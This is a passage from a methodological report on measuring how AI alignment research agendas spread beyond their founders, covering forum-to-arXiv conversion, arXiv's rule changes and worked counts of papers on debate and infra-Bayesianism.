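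All these figures depend on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that the field has "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out", so the Observatory had to write its own. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the researchers chose a broad definition that goes beyond existential risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify papers at three large machine-learning conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) was already booming by 2019, so the 0.3% figure must leave out most of it. An agenda's growth should be compared with a count of the field that uses a similar definition of safety.

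### The spread of a method and the spread of its purpose

The reward-learning clusters raise a harder problem than definitions, because their growth was not necessarily uptake of a safety agenda. Toner and Acharya included them because reward learning could help when designers struggle to specify what they want an AI system to do. But much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The three most-cited works were a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inferring a reward function from behaviour. Safety researchers took an interest in methods that roboticists were already using.

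An agenda's method can also spread without its purpose. A paper that uses debate only to get more accurate answers to mathematics problems may contain the best available evidence on when debate works. But it doesn't show that anyone outside the founders' circle is working on the agenda's original problem, and its authors may drop debate as soon as another method scores higher.

The spread of the agenda's method and the spread of its purpose therefore need separate counts. Suppose all 40 engaged papers in the example use the method, but only 25 pursue the purpose, made up of the 20 papers with a founder as an author and 5 of the 20 without one. The founder-free share is then 50% for the method but only 20% (5 out of 25) for the purpose. A funder who wants the original problem solved should care more about the 20%.

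A coder should classify a paper's purpose by what its experiments measure. The introduction is less reliable, since a sentence about safety is easy to add. If the only result is accuracy on mathematics problems, the paper adopts only the method. If the experiments test whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger model's mistakes, the paper adopts the purpose too, even if the word "safety" never appears. For theoretical papers, the coder has to make a similar judgement about what the theorems would be useful for.

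Kuhn and colleagues' measure offers a rough check when a corpus is too large to read. They divided how often a term appears in papers that cite a paper containing it by how often it appears in papers that cite no such paper. A high ratio means the term passes along citations. A word like "method" scores low because it is common in both groups of papers. In physics, two annotators agreed that 81% of the high-scoring terms they checked were important concepts.

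A measurer could calculate the ratio twice, once for the name of an agenda's method and once for the name of its problem, using only citing papers that have no founder as an author. If "debate" spread from cited papers to citing papers and "scalable oversight" did not, outsiders would probably be adopting the method without its purpose. Reading a sample of the citing papers would still be worthwhile, because outsiders may describe the same problem in other words.

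The purpose can also spread without the method. A group may read the founding paper, agree that the problem matters and try to solve it in a completely different way. Their paper may not count as engaged, but the founders may still have influenced it greatly. The measurer should therefore list such papers separately instead of discarding them with the passing mentions.

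## From forum posts to arXiv papers

All the measures so far start from papers, but many alignment ideas first appear as forum posts, and some never become papers. In the invented example, the three founders also wrote 30 forum posts on their agenda. Six became papers, which are already among the 40 engaged papers, and 24 did not. If those 24 posts counted as engaged papers, the founder-free share would fall from 50% (20 out of 40) to 31% (20 out of 64).

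Counting all posts equally would be misleading, since one may contain a full proof and another a few paragraphs of speculation. It is better to measure separately how often posts lead to papers and who writes those papers.

### Why ideas appear first on forums and laboratory sites

LessWrong is a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, created in 2018, is a curated forum for alignment research. A researcher can post an unfinished idea on either and get comments within hours from people who know the field's vocabulary. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, attribute the field's use of forums, talks and shared drafts to researchers' wish for speed.

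Laboratories also publish on their own sites. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research in its web series Transformer Circuits, which includes the articles by Bricken and Templeton mentioned earlier. These articles can be as long and technical as conference papers, and many have interactive diagrams that a PDF cannot hold. Some are also on arXiv, so anyone measuring spread has to check whether each one is.

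Citation databases are poor at tracking citations to and from forum posts and web articles. A post or web article usually has no DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register) and no arXiv number, so a database may have no record to attach a citation to. In that case, a paper can list the post among its references without changing anyone's citation count. Posts also refer to papers through hyperlinks, which citation databases generally don't collect. If an agenda began on a forum, searching for papers that cite its founding paper will miss those that cite only the original post.

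Nobody seems to have published a count of how often arXiv papers cite forum posts. In Kirchner and colleagues' paper, at least 10 of the 54 references are to posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum. A paper about alignment research will cite more posts than most, so we can't infer the average from this one. Searching the text of arXiv papers, such as the text COMET extracted to find affiliations, for the forums' web addresses could give a better figure.

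### Three transitions

A post can enter the research literature in three ways.

| Transition | What happens | Does it show independent uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder conversion | The founders turn their post into a paper | No |
| Outside conversion | Someone else writes the paper, and no founder is an author | Only if the authors have no tie to the founders and did not work under their direction |
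| Outside citation | Outsiders write an arXiv paper of their own that cites the post | Only if the paper engages with the agenda |

When an agenda's originators turn their own forum posts into arXiv papers, the work appears in a new place, but nobody new has joined the agenda. Publishing on arXiv can make others more likely to take up the agenda later, because more people will find the paper.

Outside conversion is often not independent uptake, even though it looks like it. The people most likely to write up a founder's post are those who discussed it with the founder, and a founder who is too busy to write the paper may ask a student to do it. Coauthorship distance and the acknowledgements help identify these connections, as they do for any other paper without a founder as an author.

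Many conversions are joint efforts. Scott Garrabrant wrote a forum post classifying the ways a measure stops working once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. David Manheim, who had discussed the subject with him, pressed for a paper, and they wrote it together, adding material where Manheim disagreed with the post. This would count as a founder conversion if Garrabrant were a founding author, even though the paper might not exist without Manheim.

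Outside citation is the best evidence when the citing paper engages with the idea, because researchers have then found the idea on a forum, judged it worth their time and used it in their own project. This transition is also the easiest to overcount, so the coder should exclude passing mentions of posts as well as of papers.

### Matching posts to papers

Matching posts to papers takes some care, because a paper can have more authors than the post it grew out of, as well as a different title and main result.

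1. **List the posts.** The list should leave out event notices and announcements. Kirchner and colleagues excluded posts tagged "event". It should also leave out posts that only summarise a paper already on arXiv, because there the paper came first. These choices can change the result a great deal. If 15 of the 30 posts in the example were announcements, the share that became papers would be 6 out of 15, or 40%, instead of 20%.
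2. **Follow links in both directions.** Authors often add a link to the paper at the top of the old post, and papers may mention the post in a footnote, the acknowledgements or the references. One post can have several addresses, since Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong and on viewer sites such as GreaterWrong. The measurer should search for all of them and count the post once.
3. **Compare titles and authors.** A shared author and a few unusual words in both titles are enough to make a pair worth reading. Early posts may name too few authors, because the Alignment Forum did not let all users list coauthors until 2019.
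4. **Compare the texts.** A language model can turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. Kirchner and colleagues used a model called SPECTER, which produces 768 numbers from a title and abstract. Many posts have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
5. **Read the likely pairs.** A paper counts as a conversion if its main claim, theorem or experiment is already in the post. Two people should judge this separately.
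6. **Record the dates.** The lag is the time from the post's first appearance to the first version of the paper on arXiv. A later arXiv version or the conference date would make it too long.

The usual way to compare two embeddings **a** and **b** is

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Posts and papers differ in style as well as in subject, and Kirchner and colleagues found that they tended to occupy different regions of the embedding. A cut-off that works for pairs of papers may therefore reject a post and the paper that grew out of it. Ranking avoids this problem. The example has 30 posts and 40 engaged papers, or 1,200 pairs, but a reader who checks the five most similar papers for each post has only 150 pairs to look at.

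Similarity can't show that one text came from the other. Two groups may write about the same problem at the same time, and their texts may be closer to each other than either is to its own earlier draft. Reading the pairs and asking the authors both help.

#### Pseudonyms and dates

Some forum authors use pseudonyms, which ordinary name-matching does not link to their real names. "Diffractor" had the fifth-highest number of articles in the most theoretical subfield that Kirchner and colleagues identified. If a founder posts under a pseudonym and signs the paper with a real name, the founder's conversion will be miscounted as an outside one. In the example, one such mistake would raise the number of outside conversions from 2 to 3.

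The measurer should link a pseudonym to a name only if the author has done so publicly, for instance on a profile page or in the paper itself. Otherwise the measurer should treat the author's identity as unknown, and can report the results twice, counting the author once as an originator and once as an outsider.

Reference lists are a poor source for dates, because people often give the year they looked at a web page. Kirchner and colleagues note that the Alignment Forum was created in 2018, but their reference list dates its launch announcement to 2022. A lag calculated from that entry would be four years too short.

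### Posts that have not had time to become papers

In the invented example, the founders wrote four of the six papers that grew out of posts, and other people wrote two.

| Posts (invented data) | Number | Became a founder's paper | Became someone else's paper | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two years old | 20 | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| Less than two years old | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 30 | 4 | 2 | 20% |

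The 20% figure underestimates the share of posts that eventually become papers, because it counts the ten recent posts as failures when some may become papers next year. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known.

The simplest remedy is to leave out all posts less than two years old, which gives 6 out of 20, or 30%. This must exclude every recent post, including any that have already become papers. Suppose two of the six papers had come from recent posts. The correct rate would then be 4 out of 20, or 20%. Dropping only the other eight recent posts would give 6 out of 22, or 27%, which is too high because it still counts the two recent posts that became papers.

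Leaving out recent posts also wastes some information, because a post that has gone eighteen months without becoming a paper is weak evidence that conversion is uncommon. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each post for as long as the measurer could observe it. Suppose five of the recent posts are six months old and the other five are eighteen months old. Suppose also that none of the six papers appeared in the first six months after its post, four appeared between six and eighteen months, and two appeared between eighteen months and two years.

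- Between six and eighteen months, 25 posts were under observation and 4 became papers, so 21/25 did not.
- Five more posts then drop out because they are only eighteen months old. Of the 16 that remain, 2 became papers, so 14/16 did not.

The share still without a paper after two years is 21/25 × 14/16 = .735, so the estimated rate is 26.5%.

With so few posts, the difference between 26.5% and 30% hardly matters, because the 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 20 runs from 15% to 52%. Censoring matters more in comparisons between years. The newest posts have had the least time to become papers, so a chart of conversion rates by year of posting will slope downwards at the end even if the underlying rate hasn't changed.

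A limit on the time between post and paper probably excludes more papers by outsiders than by founders, because founders can start writing the day after they post, while outsiders first have to find the post. If outsiders take three years to turn a post into a paper and founders take one, a two-year limit will make the agenda look more dependent on its founders than it is.

The two outside papers still need checking for ties to the founders. If one came from B, whose leader used to write with them, and the other from D, only one post in thirty would have led to a paper by people with no detected tie.

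### The 2022 dataset

Kirchner and colleagues made the best-known attempt to put forum posts and arXiv papers in one dataset. They collected the forum posts in March 2022, before ChatGPT, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They analysed a subset of 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They grouped these documents by their embeddings, using an algorithm that divides the data into a chosen number of clusters, and settled on five. They then looked at the most prolific authors in each cluster to decide what to call it.

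| Subfield | Documents | Main outlet | Largest possible share by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (basic theory and concepts) | 988 | Alignment Forum | 45% |
| Value alignment (working out what people want) | 670 | Alignment Forum | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | 18% |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | arXiv | 13% |
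| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | arXiv | 29% |

The clusters add up to 3,201 documents, 356 more than the posts and papers together. The last column is calculated from the published author counts. The true shares may be lower, because a document by two of the five authors counts twice.

Theoretical work tended to stay on the forum, while applied work tended to go to arXiv, so a search of arXiv alone would miss much of the theoretical work. The missing documents would come disproportionately from a few people, since five authors may have written nearly half of the work on alignment foundations. Searching only arXiv can therefore make a theoretical agenda look smaller and less dependent on its main authors than it is.

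#### The fall that was a collection error

In the first version of the data, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the papers. They had started with a bibliography from 2020 and added later papers by hand, so recent work was the most likely to be missing. The drop could otherwise have been taken as evidence that alignment researchers were withdrawing from the academic literature.

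To find it, they trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited, then ran it on everything in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and turned the fall into a steep rise.

They were almost certainly right that the fall was an error, but the size of the rise is much less certain. The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, so a random alignment paper would score higher than a random cited paper only 75% of the time. It reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, but those are easier to distinguish from alignment papers than other AI research is. If it wrongly accepted a fixed share of ordinary AI papers, its count of alignment papers would have risen simply because the AI section was growing.

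A single agenda can show the same false decline if the person measuring it starts the corpus from an old reading list and adds recent papers from memory.

The *Shallow review* is a newer collection of both posts and papers, but its compilers did not set out to match posts to papers, so anyone studying conversion would still have to do so.

### What arXiv presence does not prove

A paper on arXiv may not have passed peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it or give feedback. Moving a post to arXiv makes it easier to find and cite, but its claims may be no better tested than before.

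Absence from arXiv is also weak evidence against a piece of work, because some groups prefer to publish on their own sites. Besides the 707 arXiv papers, Kirchner and colleagues collected 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on arXiv, about a third of the total. Of these, 49 came from Distill, an online machine-learning journal, and the rest existed only as PDFs.

Others submit their work to arXiv and have it rejected. Neel Nanda submitted a PDF printout of a forum post about grokking, in which a neural network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post, then rejected a properly typeset version too, although one moderator apparently liked the content. The work later appeared on arXiv as a paper with several coauthors. The writer of a long forum series on brain-like AI also had a PDF rejected and put it on OSF, another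 repository.

#### Changes in arXiv's rules

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in the past year, mainly because language models have made papers so easy to produce. Gault (2026) sets out the sequence.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on an agenda's arXiv record |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer-science review articles and position papers must pass peer review first | Conceptual papers arrive later or appear elsewhere |
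| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, and an academic email address is no longer enough | Newcomers face an obstacle that the founders may not |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit careless AI-written papers face a one-year ban | Probably little effect on serious work |
| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month and have three active submissions | Moving a backlog of posts takes longer |

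The October 2025 rule matters most for new agendas, because many begin with an argument that some problem is important or some approach promising. A paper that argues for a view instead of reporting a result is a position paper. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement, a journal or conference must now accept such a paper before computer-science moderators will consider it. 404 Media reported that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules. arXiv also said it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month. Other subject categories may adopt the rule if they have the same problem.

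Some of these papers will go to other repositories. Stanford, for example, invites its computer scientists to put their papers in the university's own repository, which gives each paper a DOI immediately. A search limited to arXiv could make work on an agenda appear to fall when the papers had only moved.

Under arXiv's endorsement rule, an independent researcher or someone from another field may have to find an endorser, while the founders of an established agenda have usually posted to arXiv before. arXiv suggests asking someone who wrote a paper that the new submission cites, and for an outsider working on an agenda, that may well be a founder. An endorsement is private and does not involve directing the work, so a founder's endorsement shouldn't count against a paper's independence. But if some outsiders can't get endorsed, the founder-free share on arXiv will understate outsiders' work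 on the agenda.

The limit on submissions is less of an obstacle. One founder would need a year to move the 24 remaining posts in the example. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among coauthors. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*), so the rule may change again.

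The rising number of papers also affects what counts as growth. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a rise of about 40% a year. At that rate, the invented agenda would have reached 11 papers in year 4 instead of 16, so it is growing faster than arXiv too. Submissions are only a rough comparison, since arXiv rejects some of them.

Yearly counts are more useful if they mark the dates of arXiv's rule changes and include work on other sites. If counts for several unrelated agendas dip after October 2025, arXiv's rules are a more likely cause than the agendas themselves.

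### Whether to move forum work to arXiv

The main argument for moving posts to arXiv is that researchers outside the forums will find them. Google Scholar lists arXiv papers and counts their citations, and people are more likely to read a paper that others have cited. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more over the next few years. Two later papers that Manheim helped to move from forums had received none after about a year, so posting on arXiv does not guarantee readers.

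Turning a forum post into a paper can take substantial work. One researcher spent under 20 hours writing a post and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and a coauthor added another 20 to 60. Some of that time went to formatting, but much of it went to new text, figures and references that improved the work. Language models can probably do more of the formatting now, though moderators have become warier of papers that look easy to produce.

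Some forum authors object to writing for academic readers. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post urging researchers to do so, a former neuroscientist argued that academics should copy the forums instead, because journal referees discuss a paper in private and take months, while forum readers criticise a post in public within days. Another objection was that some technical work is hard to explain to people outside a subfield, and that conference peer review may be the wrong remedy for unclear writing. The reply was that too many posts are poorly written, and that authors who aimed for more clarity from the start could reach a wider audience with far less extra effort.

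The forums are most useful for unfinished ideas, which benefit from quick criticism and may be abandoned because of it. They are much less useful for a theorem or method that the founders want other people to use. An outside group can hardly test an agenda whose definitions are spread over thirty posts and their comments. Putting the main results in one paper removes that obstacle, even if most of the posts stay on the forums.

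It is hard to measure how much moving a post to arXiv increases uptake, because authors tend to move their best posts. Comparing the citations of moved and unmoved posts would confuse the effect of arXiv with the quality of the work. A fairer test would compare moved and unmoved posts that had similar readership and comments before any of them became papers, then count the later papers by outsiders that engage with each one. Thirty posts would be far too few, so the test would have to cover many agendas.

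## Two agendas measured: debate and infra-Bayesianism

Debate began in 2018 with an arXiv paper by three researchers at OpenAI. Infra-Bayesianism began in 2020 as a series of forum posts, and its earliest arXiv paper in the count below dates from 2024. The count, a small one made for this report, shows how the measures work on untidy records but can't settle how far either agenda has spread.

### The searches

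The arXiv searches took place on 4 December 2026 and used six terms:

- "AI safety via debate"
- "debate scalable oversight language models", for papers since June 2025
- "debate protocol honest debater judge experiments scalable oversight", for 2026
- "training debaters with reinforcement learning so that weak judge accuracy improves", for papers since 2025
- "infra-Bayesianism"
- "imprecise probability bandits regret credal sets Kosoy"

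Most of the older debate papers came from the reference lists of newer ones, and two came from the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The date limits favour recent work, so a rise in the yearly number of papers means little here. The last search term contains a founder's name, so it probably misses papers by outsiders.

The founders of debate are Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who wrote its first paper. The founders of infra-Bayesianism are Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. The counts exclude the founding works.

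The search records had no author names for nine debate papers from 2026, so it is unknown here whether any founders wrote them. Anyone repeating the count can find the names on the papers.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to win this game so that people could supervise them on tasks too complicated to judge directly. They argued for the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears one side can check answers to problems in the class NP, which have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most experts believe is much larger. Irving et al. also ran a small experiment with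 a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when agents competed to convince it.

Some search results were not about this idea. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "debate" for coding agents that criticise each other's programs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions debate only in passing, citing several debate papers as background to a different method. *The Oversight Game* (2025) compares its approach with debate, which it describes as the closest earlier idea, but it studies when a human should step in, and its game has no second AI. Excluding these results left 24 papers.

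#### What the papers do

Several papers extend the theory. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a game to find when honesty wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a weakness of the original scheme, in which an honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps. Under the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

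Another weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem, where a debater quickly produces a false argument that its opponent cannot quickly refute. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much human input debate needs, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes learning central to the theory.

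The first experiments with people gave mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), itself a test with human and AI judges, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that when debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also compared the two methods in 2024. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that all three studies found an advantage for debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition is harsh on consultancy, so the advantage may be smaller with a consultant who is usually right.

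Later experiments mostly use debate in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in 2024 that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, uses debate to decide which answers to reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate in training where an AI judge supplies the reward. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first debater reply to criticism raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative method.

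Two papers criticize debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still disclose information they should not, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues the claim in its title. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, with Irving and two others, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The developer would need evidence that training had made the system good at debate, that a good debater is mostly honest and stays that way in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

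Three of the 24 are doubtful. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a chapter on debate but also covers ten other proposals. Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how well oversight in general works as the supervised AI becomes more capable than its overseer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is mainly about a person questioning one model.

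A dash in the table marks a missing record. A tie of one link means an author had already written a paper with a founder.

| Year | Paper | Authors | Lead institution | Founding author | Closest known tie | Use of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* | Kovařík, Carey | – | No | – | Extension |
| 2020 | *An overview of 11 proposals* | Hubinger | – | No | – | Doubtful |
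| 2022 | Two papers on reading questions | Parrish and colleagues | New York University | No | 1 link | Test |
| 2023 | Debate and consultancy | Michael and colleagues | New York University | No | 1 link | Test |
| 2023 | Doubly-efficient debate | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Yes | Founder | Extension |
| 2024 | Debate and consultancy | Khan and colleagues | University College London | No | 1 link | Test |
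| 2024 | Weak judges of strong models | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | No | 1 link | Test |
| 2024 | Self-play training | Arnesen, Rein, Michael | New York University | No | 2 links | Test |
| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | – | Yes | Founder | Extension |
| 2025 | Safety case | Buhl and three others | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Founder | Extension |
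| 2025 | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Rahman and colleagues | – | No | – | Test |
| 2025 | *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Lang, Huang, Li | Alibaba | No | – | Use |
| 2025 | Scaling of oversight | Engels and colleagues | MIT | No | – | Doubtful |
| 2026 | *Debate is efficient with your time* | – | – | – | – | Extension |
| 2026 | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Elasky, Nakasako, Goyal | – | No | – | Use |
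| 2026 | *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | – | – | – | – | Test |
| 2026 | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | – | – | – | – | Test |
| 2026 | *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* | – | – | – | – | Criticism |
| 2026 | *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | – | – | – | – | Doubtful |
| 2026 | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | – | – | – | – | Test |
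| 2026 | *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | – | – | – | – | Extension |
| 2026 | *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | – | – | – | – | Criticism |
| 2026 | *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* | – | – | – | – | Extension |

#### The founder-free share

| Year | Papers | With a founder | Founder-free | Authors missing | Founder-free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
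| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 60% |
| 2026 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10% to 100% |
| Total | 24 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 50% to 88% |

The ranges are the lowest and highest values that the missing names allow. Even if all nine unknown papers had a founder as an author, half of the total would still have none. The table can't show a trend, because the yearly numbers before 2026 are very small and the 2026 share could be almost anything.

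#### Ties to the founders

Debate looks less independent of its founders when coauthorship is counted. Of the twelve papers up to 2025 that are not doubtful, three have a founding author, five more have an author one coauthorship link from a founder, and the paper by Arnesen, Rein and Michael is two links away. So at least nine of the twelve are within two links of a founder.

Most of these ties exist because Ethan Perez had written with Irving and Samuel Bowman had written with Amodei. Bowman is an author of both papers by Parrish and colleagues and of those by Michael and Khan and their colleagues. But his tie to Amodei comes from reports with dozens of authors, and Newman's weighting would reduce it to almost nothing. It is poor evidence that the founders had any say in the experiments at New York University. Kenton and colleagues have a stronger tie because one of them, Brown-Cohen, wrote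 the 2023 paper with Irving and only one other person.

The three remaining papers are by Kovařík and Carey, Rahman and colleagues, and Lang, Huang and Li. These papers and the 2026 paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal may come from four unconnected groups, but the number is unknown because the count did not cover these authors' other papers.

Counting institutions is no better as a measure of spread, because Irving's moves alone put debate papers in three of them: OpenAI in 2018, Google DeepMind in 2023 and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025.

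#### Forum posts on debate

Elasky and Nakasako, who are not founders of the debate agenda, posted debate experiments on LessWrong in February 2026, and their arXiv paper with Goyal followed in May. They may have turned the post into the paper, but confirming this would require comparing the main results, because the post is about running debates and the paper is about using them to assign rewards.

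Ideas from the forums have also reached arXiv without first being written up as papers. Beth Barnes and Christiano described their progress on debate in a 2020 Alignment Forum post, and at least two of the 24 papers cite it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and updates these as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one of the hypotheses is a true description of the world. That is implausible if the world contains other agents as complex as itself. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe the world only in part. For each action *x*, a hypothesis *h* allows a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent goes by the worst of them:

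value of *x* = the lowest expected reward under any distribution that *h* allows for *x*.

It then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between .3 and .7 and another between .4 and .8, and the agent knows nothing more. It plays the second machine, because the worst case is .4 there and .3 on the first.

Diffractor and Vanessa published infra-Bayesianism on 26 August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy for a podcast, and the *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, both credit Kosoy and Appel, so the founders are easy to identify.

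#### A change of vocabulary

The arXiv search for "infra-Bayesianism" returned only one paper, which was not by a founder. The founders' arXiv papers use other terms. Kosoy (2024), in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied the approach to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the results of its own choices. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, called their models "robust". Only the forum announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, makes clear that this means infra-Bayesian. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, confirmed that "imprecise bandits" were renamed "robust bandits".

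Counting papers by the agenda's name would therefore have given a founder-free share of 100%. Searching for a term the founders coined usually favours their own papers, but these founders had stopped using it in their titles.

#### The one outside group

The search did find one paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026). They built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on small problems. In one problem, the better of two options could carry a rare loss of 1,000 points. When nearly every world had this trap, a Bayesian agent that expected almost none to have it had a median regret (its shortfall from the best possible result) of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

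The title overstates the results. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations also had a median regret of 9.6. When traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse, with a regret of 39.6 compared to 0.4. The group reported these limitations openly.

The fifteen authors list fourteen institutions, from Purdue to the University of Buenos Aires, and one author is independent. But they worked as a single team in SPAR, a mentoring programme, where Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored them. Kairos and SPAR provided all the funding and logistical support. The paper mentions no tie to Kosoy or Appel.

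#### The count

| Year | Authors | Institutions | Founding author | Tie to a founder | Use of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kosoy | Hebrew University | Yes | Founder | Extension to bandits |
| 2025 | Appel and Kosoy | – | Yes | Founders | General bounds on regret |
| 2025 | Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Technion | Yes | Founder | Doubtful |
| 2025 | Wyeth and Hutter | – | No | – | Doubtful |
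| 2026 | Kosoy and Pathak | Technion, CORAL | Yes | Founder | Finds which cases a computer can solve quickly |
| 2026 | Aryal and colleagues | 14 institutions, one team | No | None stated | Use and test |

*Ambiguous Online Learning* is a doubtful inclusion because Kosoy, announcing it in a forum post of the same title, distinguishes its kind of partial hypothesis from the infra-Bayesian kind. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on agents with general utility functions is included only because a forum post about it has the infra-Bayesianism tag.

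The founder-free share is 0% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. Overall, two of the six papers are founder-free. Without the doubtful papers, the yearly shares are 0%, 0% and 50%, and the total is one of four. The four firm papers list at least 17 institutions but come from two groups, one around the founders and one around Rapoport, and the effective number of groups is 1.6. The second group may be unconnected to the founders, but the count did not include its members' other papers.

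#### The forum record

On LessWrong, by contrast, people other than the founders wrote most of the posts tagged *Infra-Bayesianism*. The tag listed 69 posts in May 2026. Founders wrote 21, other named people wrote 41 (59%), and 7 have no byline in the list. The 41 include a long critical review by David Matolcsi and many attempts to explain the theory.

This 59% isn't a founder-free share in the earlier sense, because nobody has separated the posts that engage with the agenda from those that only mention it. One is a general essay on the history of rationalism. Nine of the 41 are by Brittany Gelb, whose series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* the founders now recommend over their own introduction. She may be close to them, and if her posts don't count as outside work, the figure falls to 46%. Still, looking only at arXiv would miss most of the outside interest in this agenda.

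Three posts in the list link to arXiv, but each announces an existing paper, so none counts as a post that later became a paper. Appel and Kosoy, for example, submitted their paper on 9 April 2025, and the post appeared the next day. The idea itself reached arXiv with Kosoy's thesis, about three years and eight months after the first post.

The paper by Aryal and colleagues is a clear case of outside citation. Five of its 14 references are forum posts, and none is an arXiv paper by the founders. A search only for papers citing those arXiv papers would have missed this one firm case of outside work.

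### Changing the founders and dropping the doubtful papers

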